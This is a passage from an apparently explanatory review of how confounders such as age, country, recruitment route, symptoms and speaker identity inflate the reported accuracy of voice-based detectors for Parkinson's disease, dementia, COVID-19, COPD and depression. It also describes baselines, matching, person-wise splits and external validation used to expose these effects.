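Next they looked only at people aged 60 to 80, where patients were on average just 1.4 years older than controls. The AUC from age alone fell to 0.568, close to guessing, while the voice model's was 0.787. These AUCs came from the original predictions, so the voice model had still learned from data with the large age gap. They therefore retrained it from scratch on the 129 people in this age range. Its AUC was 0.798, though it ranged from 0.667 to 0.889 across individual folds.

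Country is a separate problem. All 62 Canadian participants in this group were patients. Shukla and colleagues gave their baseline age and sex but not country, and their published counts are enough to work out what country would have scored. A classifier that gave every Canadian a 1 and every American a 0 would rank the 62 Canadian patients above all the controls and tie the 44 American patients with them, for an AUC of

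(62 + ½ × 44) / 106 = 0.79.

Among people aged 60 to 80, 45 of the 84 patients were Canadian, so country alone would score

(45 + ½ × 39) / 84 = 0.77.

That is within 0.02 of the voice model's 0.787. Restricting the age range therefore removes one shortcut but leaves another, country, that could account for nearly the whole result. Retraining does not remove it, because the new training data also included 45 Canadian patients and no Canadian controls. A model might infer the country from accent, room acoustics or recording equipment, but how well it could do so in this dataset is unknown.

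The obvious remedy is to score Americans only. The table gives the results for Parkinson's disease, with the country column calculated from the counts.

| People scored | Patients / controls | Voice model | Age alone | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 106 / 147 | 0.843 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| Ages 60–80 | 84 / 45 | 0.787 | 0.568 | 0.77 |
| Ages 60–80, model retrained | 84 / 45 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.77 |
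| US only, all ages | 44 / 147 | 0.779 | not reported | 0.50 |
| US only, ages 60–80 | 39 / 45 | 0.726 | not reported | 0.50 |
| US only, ages 60–80, matched pairs | 28 / 28 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.50 |

Shukla and colleagues consider 0.726 the least confounded estimate. They give no confidence interval, but a standard approximation for 39 patients and 45 controls gives a range of roughly 0.62 to 0.84. For the last row, they paired American patients with controls of similar age and the same or similar sex balance overall. The voice model beat age alone by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 50.

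The American results are the best evidence in the audit that the model detects something besides age and country. They don't establish that it detects Parkinson's disease, because differences between the four American sites, which the dataset does not identify, could still help the model. The agreement between 0.787, 0.726 and 0.760 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three come from one set of predictions. Only the 0.798 comes from a separately trained model, and that model could use the country shortcut.

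### Why the dementia result cannot be separated from site

For dementia, the audit used 73 patients and essentially the same controls. The patients were 30.2 years older on average. Age alone and the voice model again scored about the same, at 0.905 and 0.895. Among people aged 60 to 80, age alone fell to 0.598 and the voice model to 0.809, which looks like the Parkinson's result.

But 70 of the 73 dementia patients were Canadian, and between the ages of 60 and 80 there were only two American patients and 45 American controls. Country alone would score (48 + ½ × 2) / 50 = 0.98 in that age range. The voice model did much worse than that, so it had not learned to identify Canadians perfectly. It is impossible to tell from this dataset how much of the model's 0.809 came from country, because that would require comparing patients and controls from the same country, and two American patients are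 too few. The dementia tie with age also doesn't confirm the Parkinson's one, because both depend on the same young control group.

### Missing tasks and different spectrograms

The same reasoning applies to facts about how a participant took part, such as which tasks they skipped. When Shukla and colleagues used every speaking task instead of eight, the AUC rose to 0.942, and they suspect that skipped tasks caused the increase.

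Although the model scores each recording separately, the tasks a person skipped can still affect their average score. If patients made most of the recordings of some task, the model can easily recognize that task from the spectrogram and learn to give any recording of it a high score. A person who did the task then gets a higher average than a person who did not, regardless of how either of them sounds. Shukla and colleagues chose the eight tasks because both groups had done them in adequate numbers, which limits this effect. A direct test of this explanation could train a classifier on only the list of tasks each person completed, with no audio, and measure how close it gets to 0.942.

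Shukla and colleagues also tested whether the model depended on how the spectrograms were computed. An earlier release of the dataset contains 442 people, at least 441 of whom are also in the current release, but its spectrograms have 201 frequency bands instead of 60. The averaged predictions of their five trained models had an AUC of 0.618 on the older spectrograms.

They conclude that the model is brittle, and that changes in the population cannot explain the fall. The first conclusion is reasonable, because most of the Parkinson's patients in the older release had probably been in the training data of four of the five models, which should have raised the score. The second is doubtful, because the comparison group changed. The models learned to separate patients from 147 controls, while the older release has 381 people without Parkinson's disease. The current release includes nearly all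 of those 381 but has only 148 controls, so most of them must have been recruited for other conditions. Telling Parkinson's disease from other disorders is harder than telling it from health. The older spectrograms were also scaled incorrectly, using averages from the newer ones. The 0.618 score combines all of these effects and does not measure how the model would do on new patients.

### How precisely a voice reveals age

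A voice model can use age as a shortcut only if it can detect age from speech. *VoxKnesset* (2026) reports how well speech models estimate age in four collections of recordings: read English, Hebrew speakers in a health study, celebrity interviews and speeches in the Israeli parliament. The best model, WavLM-Large, had an average error of 4.6 to 7.3 years.

An average error of 6 years hardly matters when two groups are 27.5 years apart. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed ages, replacing the Bridge2AI participants' true ages with such estimates would lower the AUC of age from 0.875 to roughly 0.85. A model that only estimated age could therefore have matched the voice model's AUC of 0.843. With an age gap of 1.4 years, the same estimates would be almost useless for predicting the diagnosis, so results for a narrow age range are more informative.

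Age and disease are harder to separate than a baseline assumes. Dolan (2026), in *Just a few minutes of speech may offer a window into brain*, describes a "speech clock" that estimates age from short recordings of adults in Latin America. People with dementia tended to sound older than healthy adults. In a newspaper report on the same study, *AI“语音时钟”可从声音评估衰老程度*, 张 (2026) writes that the clock combines hundreds of features, including speaking rate, pauses, pitch and vocabulary, from 2,928 Spanish speakers in five countries. The gap between vocal age and actual age was smallest in healthy people and larger in people with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. Among Alzheimer's patients, vocal age also rose with p-tau217, a blood protein that indicates Alzheimer's pathology.

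Sounding old for one's age may be a sign of dementia, but a model that relies only on how old someone sounds cannot distinguish this from normal aging. It will rate a healthy 85-year-old as ill. Removing every age-related vocal feature to fix this may also remove part of the disease signal. Sounding old for one's age is not specific to disease, since it was also associated with less education, poorer access to health care and other disadvantages in both healthy people and patients.

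### Age in other datasets

In *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice* (2023), Brenner, van Alen and colleagues measured the effect of age by changing the data instead of fitting a baseline. They used mPower, a large smartphone study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded themselves saying "aaah". Three of their four feature sets gave accuracies of about 83% when the training and test data included recordings of the same people. Accuracy fell to about 71% when each person's recordings were kept in only one of the two sets.

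They then removed participants until the two groups were equal in size and similar in age and gender. With those three feature sets, accuracy was 61% to 63% when they kept half the data and 56% to 57% when they kept a fifth. Smaller training sets also lower accuracy, so they drew random samples of the same sizes for comparison. Accuracy with a random fifth of the data was 67% to 68%, about 11 points higher than with the balanced fifth.

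Age and gender account for only some of those 11 points. The original groups differed in size, and random sampling would tend to preserve that difference, so a classifier could score above 50% in the random samples just by favoring the larger group, which it could not do in the balanced samples. Brenner and colleagues report further measures in a supplement, but the accuracies alone cannot separate the effect of group size from that of age and gender.

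Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, found a tie like the one in Bridge2AI. They used recordings of a held vowel from 30 Swedish patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and 37 controls. Twelve classifiers with different combinations of acoustic features, age, gender and symptoms had AUCs between 0.671 and 0.741. The classifier with age alone scored 0.709, and no two classifiers differed by a statistically significant amount.

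This tie was surprising because the team that collected the data had described the groups as matched on age, with averages of 72.04 and 72.13 years. Those figures were probably averages over recordings rather than people. One 80-year-old control had made 306 of the 1,246 recordings, which pulled the controls' average up. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti, who left this control out of their later analysis, counted each person once, patients were 7.7 years older than controls. A table of average ages therefore can't replace a baseline.

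Kafentzis and Arvaniti explain that leaving age out of a model's inputs is not enough, because acoustic features that change with age still carry the information. In their data, no single feature had a correlation with age above 0.45, but a classifier can combine many weakly related features into a better estimate of age. When they compared patients with controls of nearly the same age, classifiers using only acoustic features still reached up to 0.717. They could not rule out differences in recording conditions, since the dataset contains no information about phones or rooms.

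In some studies, the voice model beats a weak baseline. For *HPP-Voice*, Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) recorded 6,760 Hebrew-speaking adults counting aloud in a controlled laboratory and tried to predict 15 health conditions. For sleep apnea in men, a baseline using age scored 0.57 and a voice model that also received age scored 0.64. The difference is a fair estimate of what the voice added, although picking a good model after trying 14 exaggerates it. They trained separate models for men and women because every kind of speech feature identified the speaker's sex with an AUC of at least 0.92.

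### Getting the baseline right

A baseline can mislead in either direction. One risk is that it is too simple to capture everything age predicts. In the COPD data, ranking people from youngest to oldest gives an AUC of 0.677, while ranking them by how close they are to 78 gives 0.721, because the three oldest participants are all controls. Kafentzis and Arvaniti picked 78 after seeing the data, so 0.721 is a little optimistic, but a flexible voice model could learn a similar curve from vocal signs of age. The logistic regression that Shukla and colleagues used can in effect only rank people from youngest to oldest or the reverse, so their 0.568 for ages 60 to 80 may understate how much a network with 86 million parameters could gain from age.

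The opposite error appears in groups already matched on age, where a baseline should score 0.5. In the COPD study, ranking people by their actual age gave 0.510, but a logistic regression fitted to age, gender and symptoms scored only 0.382, which is significantly worse. Cross-validation causes this kind of error. Holding out a patient leaves slightly fewer patients of that age in the training data, so the fitted model slightly underestimates that patient's risk, and the reverse happens for controls. When age has no real effect to outweigh this small bias, the bias determines the ranking. Even a voice model that had learned nothing would look good next to a baseline of 0.382. Kafentzis and Arvaniti avoid the problem by using age itself as the score instead of fitting a model. The baselines for the matched pairs in Bridge2AI show no sign of the bias, at 0.504 for age and 0.499 for age and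 sex.

### How rarely studies report it

Shukla and colleagues surveyed 13 published studies that diagnose Parkinson's disease from voice. Seven gave the ages of both patients and controls. None reported how well demographic facts alone predicted the diagnosis, and none deliberately tested its model within a narrow age range. In one study, patients were about eight years older than controls. Its researchers excluded everyone under 50 but did not check how well age predicted the diagnosis among the rest. The survey is small, and Shukla and colleagues call its studies representative, not exhaustive, so the share of studies in the field that run either check is probably low but not zero.

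The check takes little time or skill. The audit grew out of a 2025 datathon at Emory University, where participants with no experience of voice research found the age problem in Bridge2AI within hours. Their exercises were designed to uncover bias, so they knew to look for something, but no published study using the dataset had reported the problem before. Shukla and colleagues now ask every voice study to report the ages of patients and controls, a demographic baseline on the same splits, and results for a restricted age range.

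Researchers often acknowledge this problem without testing how well age and place alone predict the diagnosis. In *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026), dementia patients were older than the other participants, and the paper lists age as a limitation for future work to address. It argues that age alone is unlikely to explain the gains from relabeling its training data, because they also appeared in outside datasets with different demographics. This is a reasonable defense of the gains, but it does not show how much of the overall accuracy depends on age.

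### What a tie with age can show

When a voice model and an age baseline have the same AUC, age alone is enough to achieve that AUC. This doesn't prove that the voice model is an age detector, because two classifiers can have the same AUC and make quite different mistakes.

Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revealing Confounding Biases* that scores calculated over a whole dataset are a major reason why speech-based health studies overstate performance. They propose a simple benchmark model to estimate how much these scores exaggerate a classifier's ability when factors like age, sex or accent can bias it.

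The Bridge2AI figures illustrate how much an aggregate score can hide. The full Parkinson's cohort has 106 × 147 = 15,582 pairs of one patient and one control, and the AUC averages over all of them. In 84 × 45 = 3,780 of them, both people are aged 60 to 80. Since the voice model scored 0.843 over all pairs and 0.787 over these, its AUC over the other 11,802 pairs must be

(15,582 × 0.843 − 3,780 × 0.787) / 11,802 = 0.86.

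The same calculation for age alone gives 0.97. Age was therefore a nearly perfect predictor on the pairs that include someone outside the range and nearly useless on the rest, while the voice model did moderately well on both. A model that was just good at estimating age from voice would have results closer to those of age alone.

Shukla and colleagues also averaged the voice model's probability with that of the age and sex baseline, which raised the AUC to 0.924. If the voice score had been only a noisy estimate of age, combining it with the true age should not have helped. The voice score therefore contained some other information, which could be signs of Parkinson's disease, of being Canadian, or both.

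The model may still have used age. Shukla and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.843 to 0.787 to age confounding, but the size of such a drop is a poor measure of how much a model uses age, because younger controls may be easier to tell from patients for other reasons, such as having fewer illnesses of any kind. A more direct check would compare the model's Parkinson's scores for older and younger healthy controls. If the older controls get higher scores, the model responds to age or to something that changes with it.

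Errors in unusual patients can also hint at a shortcut. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Fairness*, report that deep learning models detect Parkinson's disease well in elderly people but have fairness problems across ages of onset. A model that used age as a shortcut would show this pattern, since it would tend to miss younger patients, but so would a model trained on too few younger patients.

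The baseline also covers only recorded variables. In Bridge2AI, a baseline with age and sex missed the difference between countries, and nobody can build one for the individual sites. Balancing the recorded variables can even create an unrecorded difference. *Comparator Loss* (2025) chose speakers so that healthy people and people with speech-affecting conditions were comparable in age and sex. To get enough healthy speakers of the right ages, it had to include recordings made for the purpose, under more controlled conditions than the patients' recordings. On such data, an age baseline would score close to 0.5, but a voice model could still tell the groups apart by recording quality.

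## Matched groups and controlled data splits

A no-audio baseline measures how well a confounder predicts the diagnosis but leaves the confounder in the data. Researchers can also weaken the link between the confounder and the diagnosis when they recruit participants, choose which participants to analyze, or divide the data for training and testing.

Groups are best matched at recruitment, because careful recruitment also deals with confounders that nobody records. If patients and controls come through the same clinic and speak into the same microphone, a model can't infer the diagnosis from the room or the device. The data in *Comparator Loss* are a partial example. Its patients all used one voice-banking service, which builds synthetic voices for people who may lose their own. It is therefore fairly safe to compare patients whose speech had already changed with patients whose speech had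 not, but not to compare either group with the healthy speakers, who were recorded under different conditions. Monitoring studies compare recordings of the same patient from different days, which keeps age, sex and anatomy fixed. But Kafentzis and Arvaniti point out that success at monitoring is not evidence that a model can screen people who have no diagnosis.

To match participants after recruitment, researchers sort them into narrow groups, such as women in their forties with a cough and no sore throat, and keep equal numbers of patients and controls from each. From a group with 40 patients and 5 controls, they keep 5 of each and exclude the other 35 patients. In the matched cohort, gender and cough are unrelated to the diagnosis, and age is only very weakly related to it.

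Neither recruitment nor matching stops a model from recognizing individual voices, so researchers also have to split the data by person.

### The UK COVID-19 study

During the pandemic, many research groups reported that software could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a few spoken words. The UK Health Security Agency collected a large dataset to check these claims. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) analyzed recordings of 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory test. The volunteers used their own phones or computers to record coughs, sharp breaths out and a sentence about cream tea.

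They joined by two routes. Test and Trace, the national testing service, mostly tested people with symptoms, and at first the study contacted its users only after a positive result. REACT-1, a survey, tested random samples of the population. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the numbers for the 37,018 participants who had joined by late November 2021. Of the 13,997 from Test and Trace, 13,035 were infected. Of the 23,021 from REACT-1, 164 were. A classifier that knew only the route, and gave everyone from Test and Trace a higher score, would have an AUC of

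½ × (13,035 / 13,199 + 22,857 / 23,819) = 0.97.

Coppock and colleagues wrote their analysis plan in advance and trained three kinds of model. An audio spectrogram transformer given the spoken sentence performed best. When they split participants randomly between training and test sets, its AUC was 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838 to 0.854). They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no facts: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, blocked or runny nose, and whether the person had any symptom. On this set the AUC was 0.619 (0.594 to 0.644).

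Those two figures come from separately trained models, and the first model had more than twice as much training data as the second. The second model scored 0.800 on the unmatched test set and 0.619 on the matched set drawn from it, so matching accounts for that drop. The same model scored 0.818 on people who joined after November 2021 and 0.621 on a matched subset of them, which convincingly replicates the result.

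Coppock and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers that reported evidence that COVID-19 can be detected from sound. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90. The UK model's 0.846 would have been ordinary among these results. The earlier papers used other data, so the matched result doesn't prove that any particular one was wrong, but other datasets that include symptoms have the same imbalance. In one, 84% of infected participants and 49% of uninfected participants had symptoms. Pigoli and colleagues note that another early study took its uninfected participants from countries with few infections, so a model could have predicted infection status from a speaker's native language.

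### From recruitment to symptoms to sound

Two chains of cause and effect explain the high score. One is medical:

infection → symptoms → sound → model's score

The other determines who is in the dataset:

infection → enrolment ← symptoms

Infection and symptoms both made people more likely to enrol. Infected people without symptoms rarely went for a test, and few of the people who had symptoms but tested negative joined the study. Symptoms and infection were therefore much more strongly correlated among participants than in the population. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation at 0.66 among participants and 0.15 in an illustrative population where 2% of people are infected. Recruitment created much of the correlation among participants, and a model that detects a blocked nose or a tired voice benefits from it.

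The table compares the audio model with a single yes-or-no question about whether the person has any symptoms.

| Test group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the question | AUC of the audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 96% | 27% | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Simulated general population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched | 93% | 93% | 0.50 | 0.619 |

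In the first two rows, the question performs as well as the transformer. Like the link between age and voice in the Parkinson's data, this result is not proof by itself. However, the drop in performance after matching makes it much more likely that the model detects symptoms.

### Whether matching on symptoms removes real disease

COVID-19 can cause a cough, so matching on coughs removes information that a voice test could legitimately use. The 0.619 therefore estimates how well the sound predicts infection among people who report the same symptoms, not how accurate the model would be in use. Coppock and colleagues argue that the first quantity is the one that matters, because a questionnaire can ask about a cough without any recording.

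They also ran a comparison that the objection does not affect. For the simulated general population in the table, they balanced age and gender but left symptoms more common among the infected, so the audio model could raise its score by detecting symptoms. It scored 0.733, while a classifier given reported symptoms and demographic data scored 0.757, a small difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.003). The gap was wider on an outside dataset, at 0.81 for symptoms and 0.68 for audio.

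Adding the audio score to the symptoms classifier raised its AUC from 0.757 to 0.787, the study's best evidence that audio adds information beyond symptoms. The gain is statistically solid, but some of it may come from differences between the two recruitment routes, because Coppock and colleagues do not list route among the variables balanced in this test set. The gain also had little practical value. Across a range of assumed weights for needless isolation and missed infections, neither the combined classifier nor the symptoms classifier was better at every infection rate.

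Which variables to match on depends on the research question. COVID-19 does not cause a person's age or recruitment route, so matching on these removes no effect of the disease. Matching on a consequence of the disease, such as a symptom, measures how much the recording adds to what that consequence already reveals. For Parkinson's disease, matching on vocal roughness would make no sense because it is one of the signs the model should detect. An audio model that only detects symptoms could still help where people can't report them or have a reason to hide them.

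### The limits of matching

Matching removes only the confounders that researchers measure and match on. Pigoli and colleagues trained a logistic regression on participants' recorded details, with no audio. Its AUC was 0.95 with a random split and 0.59 on the matched test set, where it should have been close to 0.5. A simpler audio model, a support vector machine using openSMILE features, scored 0.60 on the matched set. Some of the recorded details therefore still predicted infection after matching. These could include age differences within a ten-year band, or symptoms that were not on the matching list, such as fever or loss of taste.

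Coppock and colleagues looked for unmeasured confounders by replacing each infected person's features with those of the most similar uninfected person. The swap prevents a classifier from using any sound that only infected people make. The support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which is still above the chance level of 0.50, so something other than the infection probably contributed to its score. They call these results inconclusive. It remains possible that none of the 0.619 reflects a distinctive sound of COVID-19.

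Matching can also fail unnoticed. Kafentzis and Arvaniti found that 8 of the 37 controls in the supposedly age-matched COPD recordings had no patient within five years of their age. Matching on one variable can also leave another unmatched, as happened with country in the age-matched Bridge2AI comparison.

Matching discards most of the data when a confounder almost determines the diagnosis. By November 2021, the UK dataset had only 962 uninfected people from Test and Trace and 164 infected people from REACT-1, so matching on recruitment route alone allowed at most 1,126 pairs from 37,018 participants. The people who remain are also unusual. Only 7% of the matched test set, about 130 people, had no symptoms, although a voice test would be most useful for this group. In the COPD data, matching left about two dozen pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the best acoustic model ran from 0.552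 to 0.859.

Testing a model on matched participants does not change the model. The transformer had an AUC of 0.619 on matched participants and 0.800 on unmatched ones, and in use it would still respond to whatever it had learned. Changing what it learns requires changing the training data. Coppock and colleagues retrained the model on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people matched on age, gender, smoking and several symptoms and lung conditions. Its AUC on the two matched test sets was 0.635 and 0.604, compared with 0.619 and 0.621 before retraining. The model did not learn a better cue when the easy one was removed, although it had only a fifth as much training data.

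The retrained model still scored 0.760 on the unmatched test set. If it had learned only a sign of infection unrelated to symptoms or recruitment route, it should have scored about the same there as on matched participants. The difference may be because of how Pigoli and colleagues split the data. To make the test set more demanding, they had put all the uninfected people from Test and Trace and all the infected people from REACT-1 in it. This left only infected people from Test and Trace and uninfected people from REACT-1 for training. Matching on symptoms could not change that, so the model could still learn to predict infection from any audible difference between the two routes.

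Kafentzis and Arvaniti report a related effect. On age-matched pairs, models that had age among their inputs scored between 0.531 and 0.679, while models trained on acoustic features alone scored between 0.665 and 0.717. They attribute the difference to the first group relying on age during training and learning less from the sound. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few pairs, but two other learning methods also favored the models trained on acoustic features alone.

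Researchers who need to keep all their participants often subtract the confounder instead. They fit a linear regression that predicts each acoustic feature from the confounder, and keep only the part that the regression does not explain. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this can add information about the confounder to the features. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.4 in people without depression and 0.5 in people with it. Subtracting each group's average gives −0.4 and 0.6 in the first group and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so any single value reveals whether the person has depression.

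Hamdan and colleagues showed that regressing out confounders can leak information into the features and inflate a classifier's score. They tested a speech classifier for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on recordings of 126 people. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, although removing confounders would normally lower it. They then shuffled the features, which destroys any real link with ADHD, and regressed out the depression score alone. The AUC was still 0.84. In these data the features were continuous, and the leak came from their uneven distributions. Decision trees and neural networks showed the effect in their tests, but linear classifiers did not. Matching avoids this problem, though Hamdan and colleagues warn that it can also inflate a score if it removes the people who are hardest to classify.

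### Scores within demographic groups

Even in a well-matched cohort, a single AUC averages over different kinds of people. Coppock and colleagues checked whether performance varied across their matched groups and found AUCs consistent with 0.62 throughout. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, found less even results for anxiety and depression.

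Their anxiety model used pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer to estimate how anxious 30 people had felt while speaking in public. African American women reported the lowest average anxiety (41.6) and Hispanic men the highest (56.8). The model's average estimate was between 50 and 52 for every group, so it missed most of the differences between them. Its error was largest for African American speakers. The groups had only two to nine people each, so the ranking might not hold in a larger sample.

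For depression they used interviews with 107 people from DAIC-WOZ, where 17 of 44 women and 14 of 63 men were depressed. Gender alone gives an AUC of

½ × (17/31 + 49/76) = 0.60,

and pitch reveals gender easily. The five acoustic features most closely related to depression were also among the 20 most closely related to gender. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by rating women as more likely to be depressed.

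Scoring men and women separately removes that advantage, because gender is constant within each group. Yang and colleagues did this using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for depressed and healthy people. With all 88 eGeMAPS features, it was 53% for women and 50% for men, where chance is 50%. They then selected the 10 features most related to depression and transformed them with a network trained to hide gender. Balanced accuracy rose to 65% for women and 63% for men. These figures come from the best of more than 20 versions, so they are optimistic. Most of the transformed versions also labeled too many men as depressed.

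Yang and colleagues also argue that a fair model should preserve real differences between groups, such as the higher rate of depression among women. A cohort matched on gender removes that difference by design. Researchers can use it to test whether a model detects depression within each gender, but not whether the model's predicted rates are right for the population.

### Speaker overlap in depression detection

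Comparing a split by recording with a split by person shows how much a model gains from speaker overlap, but if the two training sets differ in size, that difference can also affect the result. Yeh and colleagues designed their DAIC-WOZ experiment to avoid this problem.

The researchers cut interviews with 189 people into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 of the speakers. They tested every model on the same 714 segments, which were half of those from each of the 38 speakers. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers. The second was the same size but included the test speakers' remaining 714 segments. The training sets therefore differed only in whether 14% of the data came from people in the test set.

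Their penalty for encoding speaker identity is adversarial. They train a second classifier to identify the speaker from the model's embeddings, and adjust the embeddings during training to make that classifier fail. The table gives the accuracy of the three models whose speech networks Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned. XLS-R is a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0.

| Model | Overlap | No overlap | Overlap, with penalty | No overlap, with penalty |
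|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | 97.65% | 58.74% | 94.78% | 62.36% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | 98.31% | 70.31% | 96.49% | 66.57% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | 66.99% | 58.68% | 54.76% | 54.76% |

The two entries of 54.76%, and the F1 reported for them, are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every segment the same answer. The baseline for this test set is therefore about 55%, and the first model's 58.74% on new speakers is only slightly higher.

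The penalty did not reliably improve accuracy on new speakers. Across six comparisons, including those in which the speech network stayed fixed, accuracy rose in three and fell in three. Each test speaker accounts for about 2.6% of the segments, so most of these changes could come from one or two people. As with the matched COVID-19 training set, discouraging a shortcut did not make the model learn signs of the disease.

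Yeh and colleagues attribute the gap to speaker identity, but each person gave only one interview, so training and test segments from the same speaker also share a room, a microphone and a day. They removed silence and the interviewer's voice, but background sound remains underneath the speech. The experiment shows that overlap inflates the score, but it does not separate the effect of the voice from that of the recording session. Yeh and colleagues present the overlap condition as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, where a clinic already has older recordings of a patient. Real follow-up visits would take place on other days, so 97.65% is probably too high even for that use.

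### A permutation test for identity confounding

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem identity confounding and offers a way to measure it in any dataset with several recordings per person. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's recordings the same label. The researcher then splits the data by recording, so that each person appears in both the training and test sets. After that, the researcher trains a classifier and calculates its AUC. Repeating this many times with new shuffles gives a range of AUCs.

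Because the labels are shuffled at random, the classifier can't learn anything about the disease from them. It can still learn that a certain voice has the label "patient" and apply that label to the same voice in the test set. The amount by which the average AUC exceeds 0.5 therefore measures how much recognizing people contributes. If the AUC with the true diagnoses is no higher than the AUCs with shuffled labels, there is no evidence that the classifier learned anything about the disease.

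Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower voice data from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, each of whom had made at least 100 recordings. The AUCs with shuffled diagnoses centered on 0.95, and the AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them. Without the test, the classifier's result would have looked like near-perfect detection of Parkinson's disease. Matching the men on age and, where possible, education did not prevent this misleading result. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), an earlier account of the test, repeated the analysis with 30 different splits to check that the result did not depend on a particular split.

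In a task where participants tapped on the phone's screen, the shuffled scores were again high, but the true score was higher than nearly all of them, so the classifier had also learned something about the disease. With more participants, the shuffled scores fell, because it is harder to recognize one voice among 240 than among 22.

Splitting the data by person makes the test unnecessary. Standard software can do this while keeping the share of patients similar in each part, as *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) does. The test is most useful for judging existing results. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had split their data by recording.

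A screening tool will be used on people whose voices were not in its training data, so its test set should consist of such people, even if a small study then underestimates what a larger one could achieve. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person isn't always right. When data cluster by person, holding out whole people makes the test data differ systematically from the training data, so the score may not match the model's accuracy in the population. Chaibub Neto and colleagues agree that a small training set can miss some kinds of patient and make person-wise scores too low, and they recommend recruiting more people. But a small training set can't explain an AUC of 0.95 with random labels, which only recognition of individuals can produce.

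## Testing on other hospitals, corpora and languages

When researchers split their data by person, the model has to classify unfamiliar voices, but the room, the microphone and the recruitment of patients and controls stay the same. External validation can change these as well, and it is more demanding when the new data differ more.

A new split of the same data changes only the speakers. A new site, such as a second hospital following the same protocol, also changes the room, the equipment and the recruiting staff. A new corpus usually also differs in speaking task, diagnostic criteria and type of patient, because a different team collected it for its own purposes. A new language changes the speech itself, but it nearly always comes with a new corpus, so researchers can rarely measure the effect of language alone.

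### What each change costs

Many published results would not hold even on a clean new split of the same data. *The Illusion of Detection*, by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, re-examined 25 studies of depression detection and found that 12 had leaked test data into training or were at high risk of it, mostly because the same speakers appeared in both. Twenty of the 25 used the same dataset, DAIC-WOZ, so agreement among them is weak confirmation. Only one study repeated its experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the experiment's random choices. In a demonstration in *The Illusion of Detection*, the accuracy of one simple classifier ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 depending on the seed.

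Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, compared larger changes in a single design. They trained simple classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease in Czech, German and Spanish speakers, using eGeMAPS features and vectors from nine speech foundation models. The table gives the average change in balanced accuracy relative to cross-validation within one corpus.

| What changes in the test data | Change in balanced accuracy |
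|---|---|
| A second take by the same held-out people | −1.9 points |
| Other people and noisier or cleaner recordings, in the same language and tasks | −12.5 points |
| Another corpus in another language | −16.3 points |

Most of the performance loss appears even when the language stays the same. The remaining 3.8 points do not measure the effect of changing the language, because the averages cover different corpora and tasks and vary widely between models.

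The eGeMAPS classifier lost the most accuracy when recording conditions changed. In one case its balanced accuracy fell by 59 points, to at most 41%, which is worse than guessing. The cues it had learned probably indicated the opposite class in the new recordings. The average drop was 7 to 8 points for models trained on noisy recordings and tested on clean ones, and 16 to 19 points for the reverse. Noisy training data may make a model more robust, but the noisy set had only 40 people, so those models may also have been less accurate to begin with.

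### Parkinson's models outside their own corpus

Hireš, Drotár and colleagues (2023), in *On the inter-dataset generalization of machine learning approaches to Parkinson’s disease detection*, tested a convolutional network and a gradient boosting classifier on four datasets. Both performed excellently within a single dataset, but their results on new data, or even on a mixture of datasets, were "very unsatisfactory". Klempíř and Krupička (2024), in *Analyzing Wav2Vec 1.0 Embeddings for Cross-Database Parkinson’s Disease Detection*, report that these models used recordings of held vowels and that their best AUC on external data was just above 0.7.

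Newer speech models have not removed the problem. In *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* (2025), classifiers trained on one of two corpora, Neurovoz or EWA, scored only slightly above 50% on the other. Giri, Pang and Kawahara (2026), in *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection*, used the audio component of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. They first pooled Czech, German and Spanish data, with no speaker in both the training and test sets, and then left out one language at a time.

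| Source | Training data → test data | Measure | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems* | Neurovoz → EWA | accuracy | 79.6% | 51.1% |
| *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems* | EWA → Neurovoz | accuracy | 60.3% | 54.1% |
| Giri and colleagues | German, Czech → Spanish | AUC | 0.905 (pooled) | 0.850 |
| Giri and colleagues | German, Spanish → Czech | AUC | 0.905 (pooled) | 0.742 |
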